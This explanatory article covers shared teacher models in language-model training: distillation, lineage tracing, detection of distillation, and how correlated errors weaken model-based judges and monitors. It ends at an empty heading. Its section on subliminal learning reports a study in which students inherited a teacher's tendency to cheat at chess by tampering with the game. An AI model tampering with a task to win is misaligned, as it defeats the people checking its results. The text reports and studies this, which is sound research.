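# Shared teachers and the correlated errors and values of language models

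## How language models come to learn from one another

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. The first large models learned almost entirely from text written by people, which consisted of web pages, books and, later, answers from hired annotators. Developers now also use existing models, often another company's, to write, rewrite, filter and grade the text from which the next model learns.

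Researchers call a model a teacher when its outputs help train another model, the student. These outputs can be scores out of ten or yes-or-no answers, so a teacher need not write any of the text the student trains on.

The practice matters because people check models with other models. They ask one chatbot to confirm another's answer, have one model grade another's code, take a majority vote among several, or use one to monitor another. Agreement between human witnesses is stronger evidence when they have never met, and models from different developers aren't necessarily independent in that way.

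### Where other models enter training

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The developer feeds in a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data and recipe for every stage, which makes the family's training unusually easy to follow. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing a list.

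Other models already influence this stage, some by filtering web pages and some by rewriting them. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, was trained on ratings by Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so Llama's ratings help decide which pages later models read. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models turn web pages into tutorials, tables, lists of frequently asked questions and maths problems. Small models trained on a mix of these and ordinary pages beat models trained on the best plain web collection in the comparison. Using a larger model to do the rewriting brought little benefit. With the maths prompt, training on text rewritten by the 1-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 gave an average benchmark score of 15.3, compared with 14.8 for the 27-billion-weight version. For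 rewriting, at least, developers have no technical reason to all use the same large teacher.

A single model can also do several of these tasks. For NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 translated English documents into twelve Indian languages, scored its own translations from 0 to 100, and rewrote those that scored below 75. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model scoring its own work may favour it. The full corpus, which includes ten more languages that another model translated and Gemma graded, contains about 2.83 trillion tokens. NVIDIA used only a small fraction of it and is releasing the rest, so other developers can train on Gemma's phrasing without ever running Gemma.

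Towards the end of base-model training, developers often switch to a smaller, higher-quality dataset. Olmo 3's contained 100 billion tokens, more than half of them from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3 had rewritten 5.6 billion tokens' worth of mathematical web pages. A base model can therefore no longer be assumed to have been trained only on text that people wrote. A good dataset of rewritten mathematical pages already existed, but it was written by Llama, whose licence came with restrictions, so the Olmo team ran the same prompt through Qwen3. Licences may well lead many developers to use the same permissively licensed models as teachers.

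Supervised fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant. The computation is the same as in pretraining, but the text is now a request followed by a good answer, and the model learns to produce the answer. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step, this stage used about 2.3 million examples, and most of the reasoning in them came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. NVIDIA used three Chinese models for its own reasoning examples: Kimi K3 for maths and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for proofs, and GLM-5.2 for competitive programming.

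Preference training takes two answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Ettinger and colleagues took the better answers from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and the worse ones from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. Training a development version of the student to imitate the better answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas training it on the contrast between the two answers raised the score to 72.9. The difference between a weak Qwen and a strong one therefore helped the student at this stage, and a teacher can evidently be useful in this way even after imitating its answers no longer helps.

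In training on rewards, the student writes several attempts instead of learning from a ready-made answer. Something scores each attempt, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the scorer can be a set of tests, so no teacher is needed. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the Olmo team used Qwen3 32B to score those attempts from 0 to 1. The same model had written the preferred answers one stage earlier. In this stage, the student learns Qwen's preferences through the scores, without seeing any text Qwen wrote.

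A model's lineage is the whole chain of models and datasets that shaped it, by any of these routes or by a direct copy of weights. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) verified more than a thousand recorded dependencies behind four releases and found that other models were used far more often to work on the data than as a source of weights.

### Distillation, with and without the teacher's probabilities

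Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the method and pointed out that the probabilities a network assigns to wrong answers also carry information. For example, a photograph of a BMW has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot.

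That information sits in the teacher's probabilities. Write $p_T(x \mid c)$ for the probability that the teacher gives to token $x$ after the text $c$, and $p_S(x \mid c)$ for the student's. Training on probabilities makes the student minimise

$$\sum_x p_T(x \mid c)\,\log\frac{p_T(x \mid c)}{p_S(x \mid c)},$$

a quantity that is zero only when the two agree on every token. NVIDIA did nearly this with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Over a trillion tokens of text, the student matched a larger NVIDIA model's probabilities for the 128 likeliest next tokens, with the remaining probability lumped together, and a tenth of the weight in the training objective stayed on the token that really came next.

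In a later stage, NVIDIA had the student, this time the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super, generate answers and the teachers score them token by token. The update for each token is proportional to $\log p_T - \log p_S$, where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give that token. If the teacher gives a token 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the difference is about +1.1 and training makes the token more likely. If they give it the same probability, the update is zero.

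The other form uses text alone. The teacher writes an answer, and the student trains on it by minimising $-\log p_S(y \mid c)$ for each token $y$ the teacher chose. Averaged over endless samples, this is $-\sum_x p_T \log p_S$, which differs from the expression above only by a term that the student cannot affect. Training on text therefore moves the student towards the same distribution, but more noisily. If a teacher would answer "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "it depends" otherwise, its probabilities give the split directly, but recovering it from text takes hundreds of answers, since each shows only one side.

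In practice, developers discard the teacher's answers that fail a test or contradict a known solution before training the student on the rest. This should stop some of the teacher's errors from reaching the student, at least where somebody can check the answers. In an early demonstration, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for under $500. The student behaved much like its teacher and also gave short answers.

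A company that trains its model on another company's model usually has only text to learn from, because developers that sell access to a model return its answers but keep its weights and full probabilities private. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation of a company's own models as routine, but accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting responses from its model Claude in breach of its terms of service. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade answers against a rubric, which made it a source of training rewards. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese rivals, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train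 homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone who downloads the weights can compute every probability. Even so, NVIDIA matched probabilities only within its own family of models and used outside models for text and scores. One likely reason is that matching probabilities token by token normally requires both models to split text into the same tokens.

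### One example, from teacher to student

Suppose a developer builds a student model whose pretraining text runs to the end of 2025. To collect fine-tuning examples, the developer asks a rival's older model what it costs to post a letter abroad. This teacher model replies with the rate, states that the figure dates from its last update in June 2024, and suggests that the user check the postal service's website before buying stamps. Nothing is wrong with this reply. An automatic grader gives it full marks, and the developer adds the question and answer to the training set.

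Before fine-tuning, the student has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of opening an answer about prices with "As of my last update in June 2024". Training on one answer that opens this way raises the chance a little, both for that question and for similar ones, because the same weights produce the answers to all of them. After training on several thousand such answers, the chance might be 60 per cent. Then a user asks about the deadline for a tax return, which no training example mentioned. The student names a deadline "as of my last update in June 2024" and recommends the tax office's website.

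The habit of sending people to an official source is a small expressed value, a priority that shows in the model's answers regardless of what, if anything, lies behind it. The date was correct for the teacher but is an error when the student repeats it. If a second company trains its own model on the same teacher, a user who asks both students when their knowledge ends will get June 2024 from each, and may well take the agreement as confirmation.

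Something similar happened with OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that its developers removed examples containing a date cutoff left over from machine generation, because such examples were associated with invented cutoffs and with answers that began "As an AI language model...". This was an observation made during development, not a controlled experiment. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also filtered out mentions of other developers and reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values", though such a filter catches only what its developers thought to look for.

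### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about shared teachers runs as follows. Each step comes with the kind of finding that would sink it.

1. Many developers draw on a few teachers. This would be false if lineages fanned out to dozens of unrelated teachers, or if most developers relied on their own models alone. ByteDance may be one that abstains: according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, its founder Zhang Yiming reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as the cost. One such company leaves "many" standing, and a long list of them would not.

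2. Students take on their teachers' errors and values, including, if some experiments are right, traits that leave no visible sign in the teacher's text. The natural test takes several copies of one base model and trains each on a different teacher's answers. If the copies end up no nearer to their own teachers than to anyone else's, in their mistakes and in the priorities they express, the premise fails. It also fails if filtering and later training reliably wash the resemblance out.

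3. So models from different developers err and judge alike. Researchers can measure this without knowing anyone's lineage. It is false if such models share wrong answers no more often than their accuracy and luck would produce, and if their answers to contested questions show no family likeness. It could also be true for a different reason. Developers train on much the same web, and a misconception that is common there can reach every model with no teacher in between. The likeness would then be real, the "so" would be mistaken, and a change of teachers would cure nothing.

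4. Judges, votes and oversight by a second model work only so far as the models differ. Three models that each miss one question in ten will all miss the same one once in a thousand questions if their errors are independent, and once in ten if their errors coincide. The evidence against this premise would be a model that catches the mistakes of its own near-copy as well as it catches a stranger's. That isn't absurd. Checking a proof can be easier than finding one, and a checker that runs the code or looks up the source gets information that owes nothing to its lineage.

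5. So such checks are weaker than the number of developers suggests. Panels of models from several developers would refute this if they did as well as the same number of independent models of equal accuracy. Short of that, the size of the shortfall matters more than its existence. Five models worth four and a half independent votes satisfy the premise, and so do five worth one and a half, but only the second panel would give anyone a reason to stop relying on it.

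## Which models share a teacher, and how this can be known

A model's lineage consists of every model and dataset that helped to determine its weights, whether directly or through any number of other models and datasets. Two models share a teacher if both their lineages include outputs of the same third model.

Copied weights and generated training data are easy to confuse because many models have both, from different sources. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six small models that it had trained on text from its large reasoning model, R1. One started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another from those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. These two share a teacher but started from different weights. The Qwen-based one also shares its starting weights with every other model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including models never trained on R1's text, so calling it just "a Qwen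 model" or "a DeepSeek model" omits either its teacher or the source of its weights.

Adhikesaven and colleagues also distinguish direct from indirect dependencies. A dependency is direct if the upstream model or dataset affected the training or the weights. A direct dependency of a direct dependency also counts as direct, even eight steps upstream. An indirect dependency influenced the developers' decisions without entering training, such as a benchmark that helped them choose between two recipes or a method they adopted from an earlier paper. Works they only cite and models they only compare against count as neither. Lineage, as used here, covers only direct dependencies.

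SmolLM3, a small model from the company Hugging Face, trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. A classifier trained on Llama's ratings, like the one behind FineWeb-Edu, chose the pages. Llama wrote nothing that SmolLM3 trained on, and SmolLM3's documentation page doesn't name it. The definition still places Llama in SmolLM3's lineage, because different ratings would have produced a different collection. The tie is presumably weaker than if Llama had written the pages, since its ratings only affected which pages were kept.

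Whether a judge counts as a direct dependency depends on how its scores are used. Qwen3 32B is a direct dependency of Olmo 3 because it scored answers during Olmo 3's training on rewards. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super has a similar dependency, because NVIDIA built the model that scored its answers on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. Two developers thus rewarded their models using scores from the same family. If those judges had only graded the finished models for a table of results, they would not belong in the lineage. A judge is harder to classify when its scores decide which of several trained versions the developer releases. Adhikesaven and colleagues would class that judge as indirect, although picking one set of weights out of many is also a way of shaping the weights. The effect is probably small with two versions and much larger with hundreds.

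When a student trains on text that model A wrote and model B reworded, both models belong in its lineage, since removing either would change what the student trained on. The definition doesn't specify how much each contributes, which only experiments can determine. B might replace all the phrasing but leave A's reasoning and mistakes intact, and the student might then resemble B in style and A in its errors.

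### What developers declare

Much of the record is public but scattered. Successive links in a chain may appear in a technical report, on a dataset's description page and in a configuration file. Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth, a system that uses an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to read these sources. It collects the official papers, description pages, blog posts and code for a release and lists every model and dataset they mention, along with the relevant passage. Then it works out which names refer to the same thing. "Olmo 3 32B" in a paper, for example, could mean any of several released versions, and if the evidence doesn't settle which, the system leaves the version unspecified. Next it records each relationship as a link between two items, with a description and a supporting passage, and rejects links that have no support. Finally it repeats the procedure on the items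 it has found, using their own documents to trace the links further upstream.

The researchers first tried to draw such a map by hand, as a standard for comparison, but after many hours they still hadn't found every link for a single model. The share of true links that ModSleuth finds is therefore unknown. To check whether the links it reports are real, a second Claude model read the evidence for each one, searched for independent confirmation and judged it verified, refuted or unclear. The results include only verified links. The researchers acknowledge that a misreading common to Claude models could go uncaught, because Claude models did both the finding and the checking.

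The researchers chose four well-documented releases to trace: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, SmolLM3 and DR Tulu, a model that the Allen Institute for AI trained to research a question and write a long answer. ModSleuth recovered 1,060 verified links, while the best general-purpose system they tried, GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt, found 314.

| Release | Developer | Verified links | Models and datasets upstream | Longest chain | Share of links from outside the developer |
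|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 305 | 409 | 8 steps | 75% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | 613 | 465 | 5 steps | 76% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 98 | 78 | 3 steps | 76% |
| DR Tulu | Allen Institute for AI | 44 | 17 | 2 steps | 82% |

The last column uses a wider count of 1,654 verified links, which includes upstream links the system found while investigating something else. It also counts datasets alongside models, although a collection of web pages from another organisation is not a teacher. Among links that start from a model, the outside share is even higher, at 85 per cent for SmolLM3, 87 per cent for Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, and 89 per cent for DR Tulu, though the figures for SmolLM3 and DR Tulu are based on only about twenty links each. Of the 1,654 links, 350 involve generating, filtering or otherwise working on training data and only 28 involve copied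 weights, so a family tree based on weights alone would miss nearly all of the teachers.

These outside models come largely from a few families. Qwen accounts for 552 direct upstream links on the full map, about as many as Llama (264), DeepSeek (162) and GPT-4 (125) together. Qwen's links reach 167 different models and datasets. Adhikesaven and colleagues counted 70 uses of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to generate, rewrite, filter or judge data, and 43 of DeepSeek-R1. Licences add to the concentration. The Olmo team rebuilt two further datasets with Qwen models in place of the original teachers, and from a mixed NVIDIA collection it kept only the DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning that did not involve Llama.

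This supports the first premise, that many developers draw on a few teachers, but a count of links is a crude measure. A dataset that comes in thirty versions could add thirty links, even though the teacher produced the data only once. The count also doesn't reflect how much of each dataset was used. In a mixture that NVIDIA used for training on rewards, one maths dataset makes up 1.36 per cent and another 5.44 per cent, yet each counts once. The researchers had to combine mixture files, description pages and a data-preparation script to recover even those percentages. There are also exceptions to the concentration, such as the preference data for Tulu 3, an earlier Allen Institute family, which include answers from the models of at least six organisations.

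DR Tulu's main paper names OpenAI models as the source of its training data, but an appendix mentions that some fine-tuning examples came from ScholarQA, an existing Allen Institute system that answers questions from the scientific literature. ScholarQA's code calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default. Claude is therefore very probably one of DR Tulu's teachers, although this inference rests on the default setting rather than a log of what ran. Anyone who picked Claude as an outside judge of DR Tulu could not easily have learned of the connection.

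The declared links are only a lower bound, because ModSleuth relies on official sources and can't find a link that no developer documented. A missing link is therefore very weak evidence that two models are independent, although a verified link is good evidence that they are connected. Gaps in the documentation also cut short the chains of teachers that ModSleuth traces. A model such as Qwen3 may seem to have few teachers because Alibaba has disclosed few, and two teachers that look unrelated may have learned from the same model.

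These four releases are also weak evidence about closed models. The researchers chose them because they were well documented, yet almost a quarter of the links on the full map appear only in training code, which closed developers seldom publish. The four releases could overstate or understate how much closed developers train on other companies' models. A company with the strongest model available has less to gain from using others, and its rivals' terms of service restrict what it may do with their outputs. But a closed developer that did train on a rival's model would have good reason not to disclose it.

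### What companies and governments allege

For undeclared teachers, much of the public evidence consists of accusations. Anthropic published a detailed one in February 2026, reporting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Even DeepSeek's total, the smallest, is nearly three times the 52,000 examples used to fine-tune Alpaca.

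The attribution is based on network addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, and on some corroboration from other companies. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

In 2024, Microsoft researchers noticed people with suspected ties to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security. OpenAI has since accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

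In September 2026, three US security agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the companies accused of distilling American models, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies also named specific products trained on the data. They state as fact that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, and that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data from a dozen American models.

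Part of that last claim can't apply to the original R1, which came out in January 2025, before some of the listed models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 a month later, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in the second half of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions that DeepSeek released under the same names. Either way, the list doesn't reliably show which teacher shaped which model.

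China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American firms use too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the US advisory as a smear, as Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The accused companies had not responded to Anthropic's and OpenAI's charges by 20 July 2026, according to Сизов (2026), in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*. When US officials made their claims about Kimi K3 that month, some outside researchers objected that evidence was lacking, and some of them credited the model's own technical innovations, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

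The commerce ministry is right that American firms distil Chinese models, since Kimi K3 is one of the teachers of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5. If the agencies are correct that Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude, then Claude is an indirect teacher of Nemotron 3.5, and someone who checks Nemotron's maths with Claude is using a related model.

Evidence of querying, however, does not prove training. An accuser has to show that the accounts belonged to the company, that the company kept the answers, and that it used them to train a particular model. Anthropic's evidence is strongest on who sent the requests. The requests were numerous and repetitive and asked for written-out reasoning, so training is by far the most likely purpose. But companies also query rival models to run benchmarks or get work done. The NSA, CISA and FBI themselves report that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own programming. A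 company may also collect data and then discard it.

Documents written by the people who did the training are better evidence on this point. The Reuters review that AsiaOne carried is valuable because it draws on such documents, though an academic paper may describe an experiment that didn't involve a commercial model. A query log that shows no prompts from a company doesn't rule out Claude as a teacher, because the company could have trained on a public dataset that Claude wrote, or on the outputs of one of Claude's students.

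### Looking for the teacher in the student's behaviour

If neither the documents nor the logs show which teacher a student model had, the student's own behaviour may. The obvious test is to ask the model who it is. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic procedure that repeatedly revised 50 starting prompts to get past each model's trained self-description. GPT-4o-mini flagged answers that contradicted the facts. The strict version of the score counts only answers in which the model claims to be another known system, such as Claude. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 produced the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao produced almost none. Doubao's result is consistent with ByteDance's reported ban on distilling rivals.

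The results for base models cast doubt on this measure. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.208, while the version trained as an assistant scored 0.001. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.288, above Qwen-Max's 0.25, even though Lee and colleagues elsewhere place Llama among the less distilled models. They conclude that base models are more heavily distilled. A simpler explanation is that the web contains many pasted chatbot conversations, which base models imitate, and that assistant training then teaches the model its own name. When a model claims to be another chatbot, text from or about that chatbot must have reached it somehow, but a developer can remove the false claim by training the model to give the right name.

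The other measure is a judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how closely a model's answers resemble GPT-4o's. Qwen-Max averaged 4.17, close to the 4.24 of an earlier version of GPT-4o, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged 3.63. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data, its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after the first pass to 4.22 after the third. So imitation makes answers more alike, but similar answers can also have other causes, such as shared web text or a shared tendency toward tidy replies.

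Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, deal with this by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They first choose a reference, which is an older model from the same family, ideally from before the suspected distillation. They then put the same public prompts, about 200 of them, to every candidate teacher and keep the answers. For each answer $y$ they compute the loss $\ell(y)$, which is the average of $-\log p$ over its tokens, once with the reference's probabilities and once with the student's. The score is the difference:

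$$f(y) = \ell_{\text{reference}}(y) - \ell_{\text{student}}(y).$$

A positive score means the answer has become more probable since the earlier version. The candidate whose answers have the highest average score is the best guess for the teacher. The tester needs only text from the candidate teachers, but must be able to get the student's probabilities for a given text, which in practice usually requires an open-weight student.

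An invented example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose teacher A's answers have a loss of 1.20 under the reference, which is the earlier version of the student, and 0.90 under the student. Teacher B writes plainer text, with losses of 0.80 and 0.75. The loss fell by 0.30 for A's text and only 0.05 for B's, so A is the better guess. The student's loss alone would point to B, because B's text is easier to predict.

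Rawat and colleagues tested the method on students whose teachers they knew. They trained four small models on the outputs of three teachers, using two sets of mostly mathematical prompts, and kept the 19 students that had improved. The score identified the true teacher from four candidates for all 19. Using the student's loss alone gave the wrong teacher every time the true one was Qwen3 8B or OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The test prompts didn't have to resemble the training prompts, and programming questions worked about as well as maths.

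In one experiment, the test identified the teacher after only 32 training examples. It may be too sensitive for some purposes, since a trace left by so few examples may not affect the student's mistakes.

The choice of reference matters more. For students built on an instruction-tuned Llama, with GPT-OSS as the teacher, replacing the instruction-tuned reference with a base model cut accuracy from 100 per cent to zero. Unusual instructions to the teacher also made it harder to identify. When the researchers had Llama answer in a special format unknown to the tester, the score identified the teacher for only two of the four students. Showing each candidate some of the student's answers as examples to follow raised this to three.

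The method also worked on seven public models known to have been trained on R1's outputs: DeepSeek's six small models and s1.1-32B, a research model. It ranked R1 first among ten candidate teachers for all seven. When Rawat and colleagues removed R1's reasoning and scored only its final answers, R1 no longer ranked first for any of them.

The explanation is probably that the shortened text left out most of what R1 had written. On one set of prompts, R1's full outputs averaged about 5,090 words and its final answers 284, so about 94 per cent was missing. Short answers alone don't cause the problem, because the score still identified Llama 3.3, which writes no separate reasoning. The method has difficulty when a student has learned from reasoning that the tester can't see. OpenAI's o1, for instance, shows users only a summary of its reasoning, which puts it at a disadvantage against an open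 model like R1 in any such ranking. This limits the method in cases where companies allege that somebody copied a closed model.

In the tests so far, the true teacher was always among the candidates. In a real investigation it may not be, so the tester also has to decide whether to name anyone at all. Rawat and colleagues report distillation only if the same candidate ranks first on both sets of prompts and its lead over the second-best candidate is clearly above a threshold each time. They tuned the threshold on their own 19 students, where it classified 65 of 76 cases correctly. On the seven public models it was right in only 15 of 28 cases, about as many as random guessing would get, since the true teacher was present in half of them.

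They then tested the procedure on models left out when setting the threshold. When they left out one of the four student models, they got no false detections on it. When they left out a teacher instead, and also removed it from the candidates, the test identified the wrong teacher for 5 of the 19 students. Llama 3.3 leaves such a faint mark that the test detected only one of its seven students even when Llama was among the candidates. For the public models, setting the threshold on six and testing the seventh gave 26 correct results out of 28, but R1 had taught all seven. The procedure seems reliable for new students of a familiar teacher, but much less so when the teacher is one nobody thought to include, a possibility an investigator can seldom rule out.

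Rawat and colleagues then tested three models whose teachers are unknown, and they call the results preliminary. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the preview version from November 2024 gave them a good reference. DeepSeek-R1, which came out between the preview and the final version, ranked first among the candidate teachers by a wide margin. QwQ-32B and R1 wrote most of the reasoning in Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples, so if QwQ-32B did learn from R1, Olmo 3 had something closer to one teacher than two.

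For R1, the reference was an older and much smaller DeepSeek model, and o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers. A separate test supports the link to o1. Because o1 uses unusual typographic characters more often than other models do, the researchers compared R1's loss on o1's original text with its loss on a copy in which codes replaced those characters. Relative to the reference, R1's loss was 0.94 higher on the copy. For four students that the researchers had trained on o1, the gap was only 0.06 to 0.07. R1's gap is some thirteen times as large as theirs, which makes the result suspicious, and it may be partly due to the poor reference. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Neither o1 nor QwQ is on the US agencies' list of the models that DeepSeek used.

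GPT-OSS had no suitable reference model, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ preview ranked highest as possible teachers. The ranking could mean that GPT-OSS learned from them, but a common teacher could also produce it without any text passing from China to OpenAI. OpenAI's o1 is a plausible teacher of GPT-OSS and possibly of the other two, and its hidden reasoning lowers its rank. The models would be related either way, so this ambiguity matters less for the question of shared teachers than it would in court.

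Chen and Du (2026), in the short conference paper *Poster*, address the narrower question of whether a particular suspect model learned from a particular teacher. Starting from the suspect's base model, they train 50 copies on the teacher's written reasoning and 50 on reference answers that don't come from the teacher. They measure how well each of these "shadow models" predicts the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions, then check which group the suspect resembles. Results on a single question barely distinguish the two groups, but the sum over all 500 separated them completely. The test correctly classified every suspect as distilled or independent.

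Unlike a ranking of candidates, this gives a probability of error. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{M+1},$$

where $M$ is the number of independent shadow models and $k$ is how many of them match the teacher at least as well as the suspect does. With 50 of them, the smallest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The tester must have questions the suspect was trained on, be able to copy its training method, and pay for a hundred training runs. A company like Anthropic might find such questions in its own logs, and copying the training would be easier if the suspect's weights were open. Even then, a low p-value doesn't exclude a different teacher with a similar style, because the independent shadow models used for comparison learned from reference answers and not from another model's reasoning.

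In a small trial relevant to the case of model A and model B, Chen and Du trained suspect models on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning, some written by the teacher itself and some by a Mistral model. The evidence of distillation was weaker with the teacher's own paraphrases and weakest with Mistral's, but the test still flagged every suspect at a looser threshold of 0.05. One rewording by another model was therefore not enough to hide the original author. It is still unknown whether the rewriter leaves a mark of its own, and Rawat and colleagues do not say whether their score would identify the original author or the rewriter.

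## What a student inherits from its teacher

A shared teacher makes two models alike only if each inherits something from it, which is the second premise. A student could inherit content stated in the training text, such as a false date or an opinion about a politician. It could also inherit a way of responding, including the length and tone of its answers, the requests it refuses and the company it names as its maker. It could even inherit traits that are never mentioned in the training text.

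### What the text says and how it says it

Ordinary fine-tuning passes visible content from teacher to student, and a small number of examples can be enough. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 90 answers that all named the owl. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers to questions that asked it to choose an animal, while the fine-tuned copies mentioned them every time.

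A student can inherit a claim from a model it isn't related to. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had Qwen3-32B write documents presenting one animal, such as the bear, as the animal people love most. They then trained small models from the Pythia family, which comes from a different developer, on these documents. After training, tokens related to the animal appeared among the model's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as before. A wrong date or a political slogan could presumably pass from one developer's model to another's in the same way as this invented claim.

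The detection experiments by Rawat and colleagues are good evidence that students inherit their teacher's manner, since the students came to write more like their own teachers and not just more like chatbots in general. But the experiments' score measures wording, and a student could pick up its teacher's phrasing without its mistakes or priorities.

*LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) traces the influence of synthetic data on a wider range of traits, using more than 26 measures of textual style, social bias, toxicity and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). Neither these categories nor the experiments with owls and bears cover whether a student gives the same wrong answers as its teacher. On this evidence, the claim that students inherit particular factual errors is an inference from how training works.

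The inference that a student will inherit its teacher's error is strong when the wrong answer is in the training set, but even then the student may not repeat it, because it may have read the right answer many times in pretraining. Filtering for correctness would also stop some errors, but it would not remove political leanings or value priorities, since there are no correct answers to check them against.

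### Traits that the training data never mention

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a stranger kind of inheritance, which they named subliminal learning. Later teams have mostly followed their procedure:

1. Researchers give a model a trait, usually through a system prompt, which is an instruction placed ahead of the conversation. It might tell the model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
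2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. In the original experiments it removed between 23 and 38 per cent of them.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining replies, often about 10,000 of them. This student never sees the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings, and compare its answers with the untrained model's. The better experiments also include a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

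The student often acquires the teacher's preference. In one experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time.

Harmful traits can pass this way too, not just harmless ones like a love of cats. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, made a Qwen model cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by tampering with it. They trained three students to match the model's probabilities while it continued number lists. These students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model and at most 7.3 per cent for the controls.

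Skills can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues taught a model to count letters in a string of words, then had it answer ordinary instructions and removed anything related to counting or spelling. Training a student on the remaining answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent in their best setting, while the teacher scored 95.2 per cent. In the basic version of the experiment, the student didn't improve when the answers came from a teacher that hadn't been taught to count. This matters for correlated errors because it shows that a teacher can change which questions a student gets right without supplying any examples of them.

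### Why a shared starting point matters

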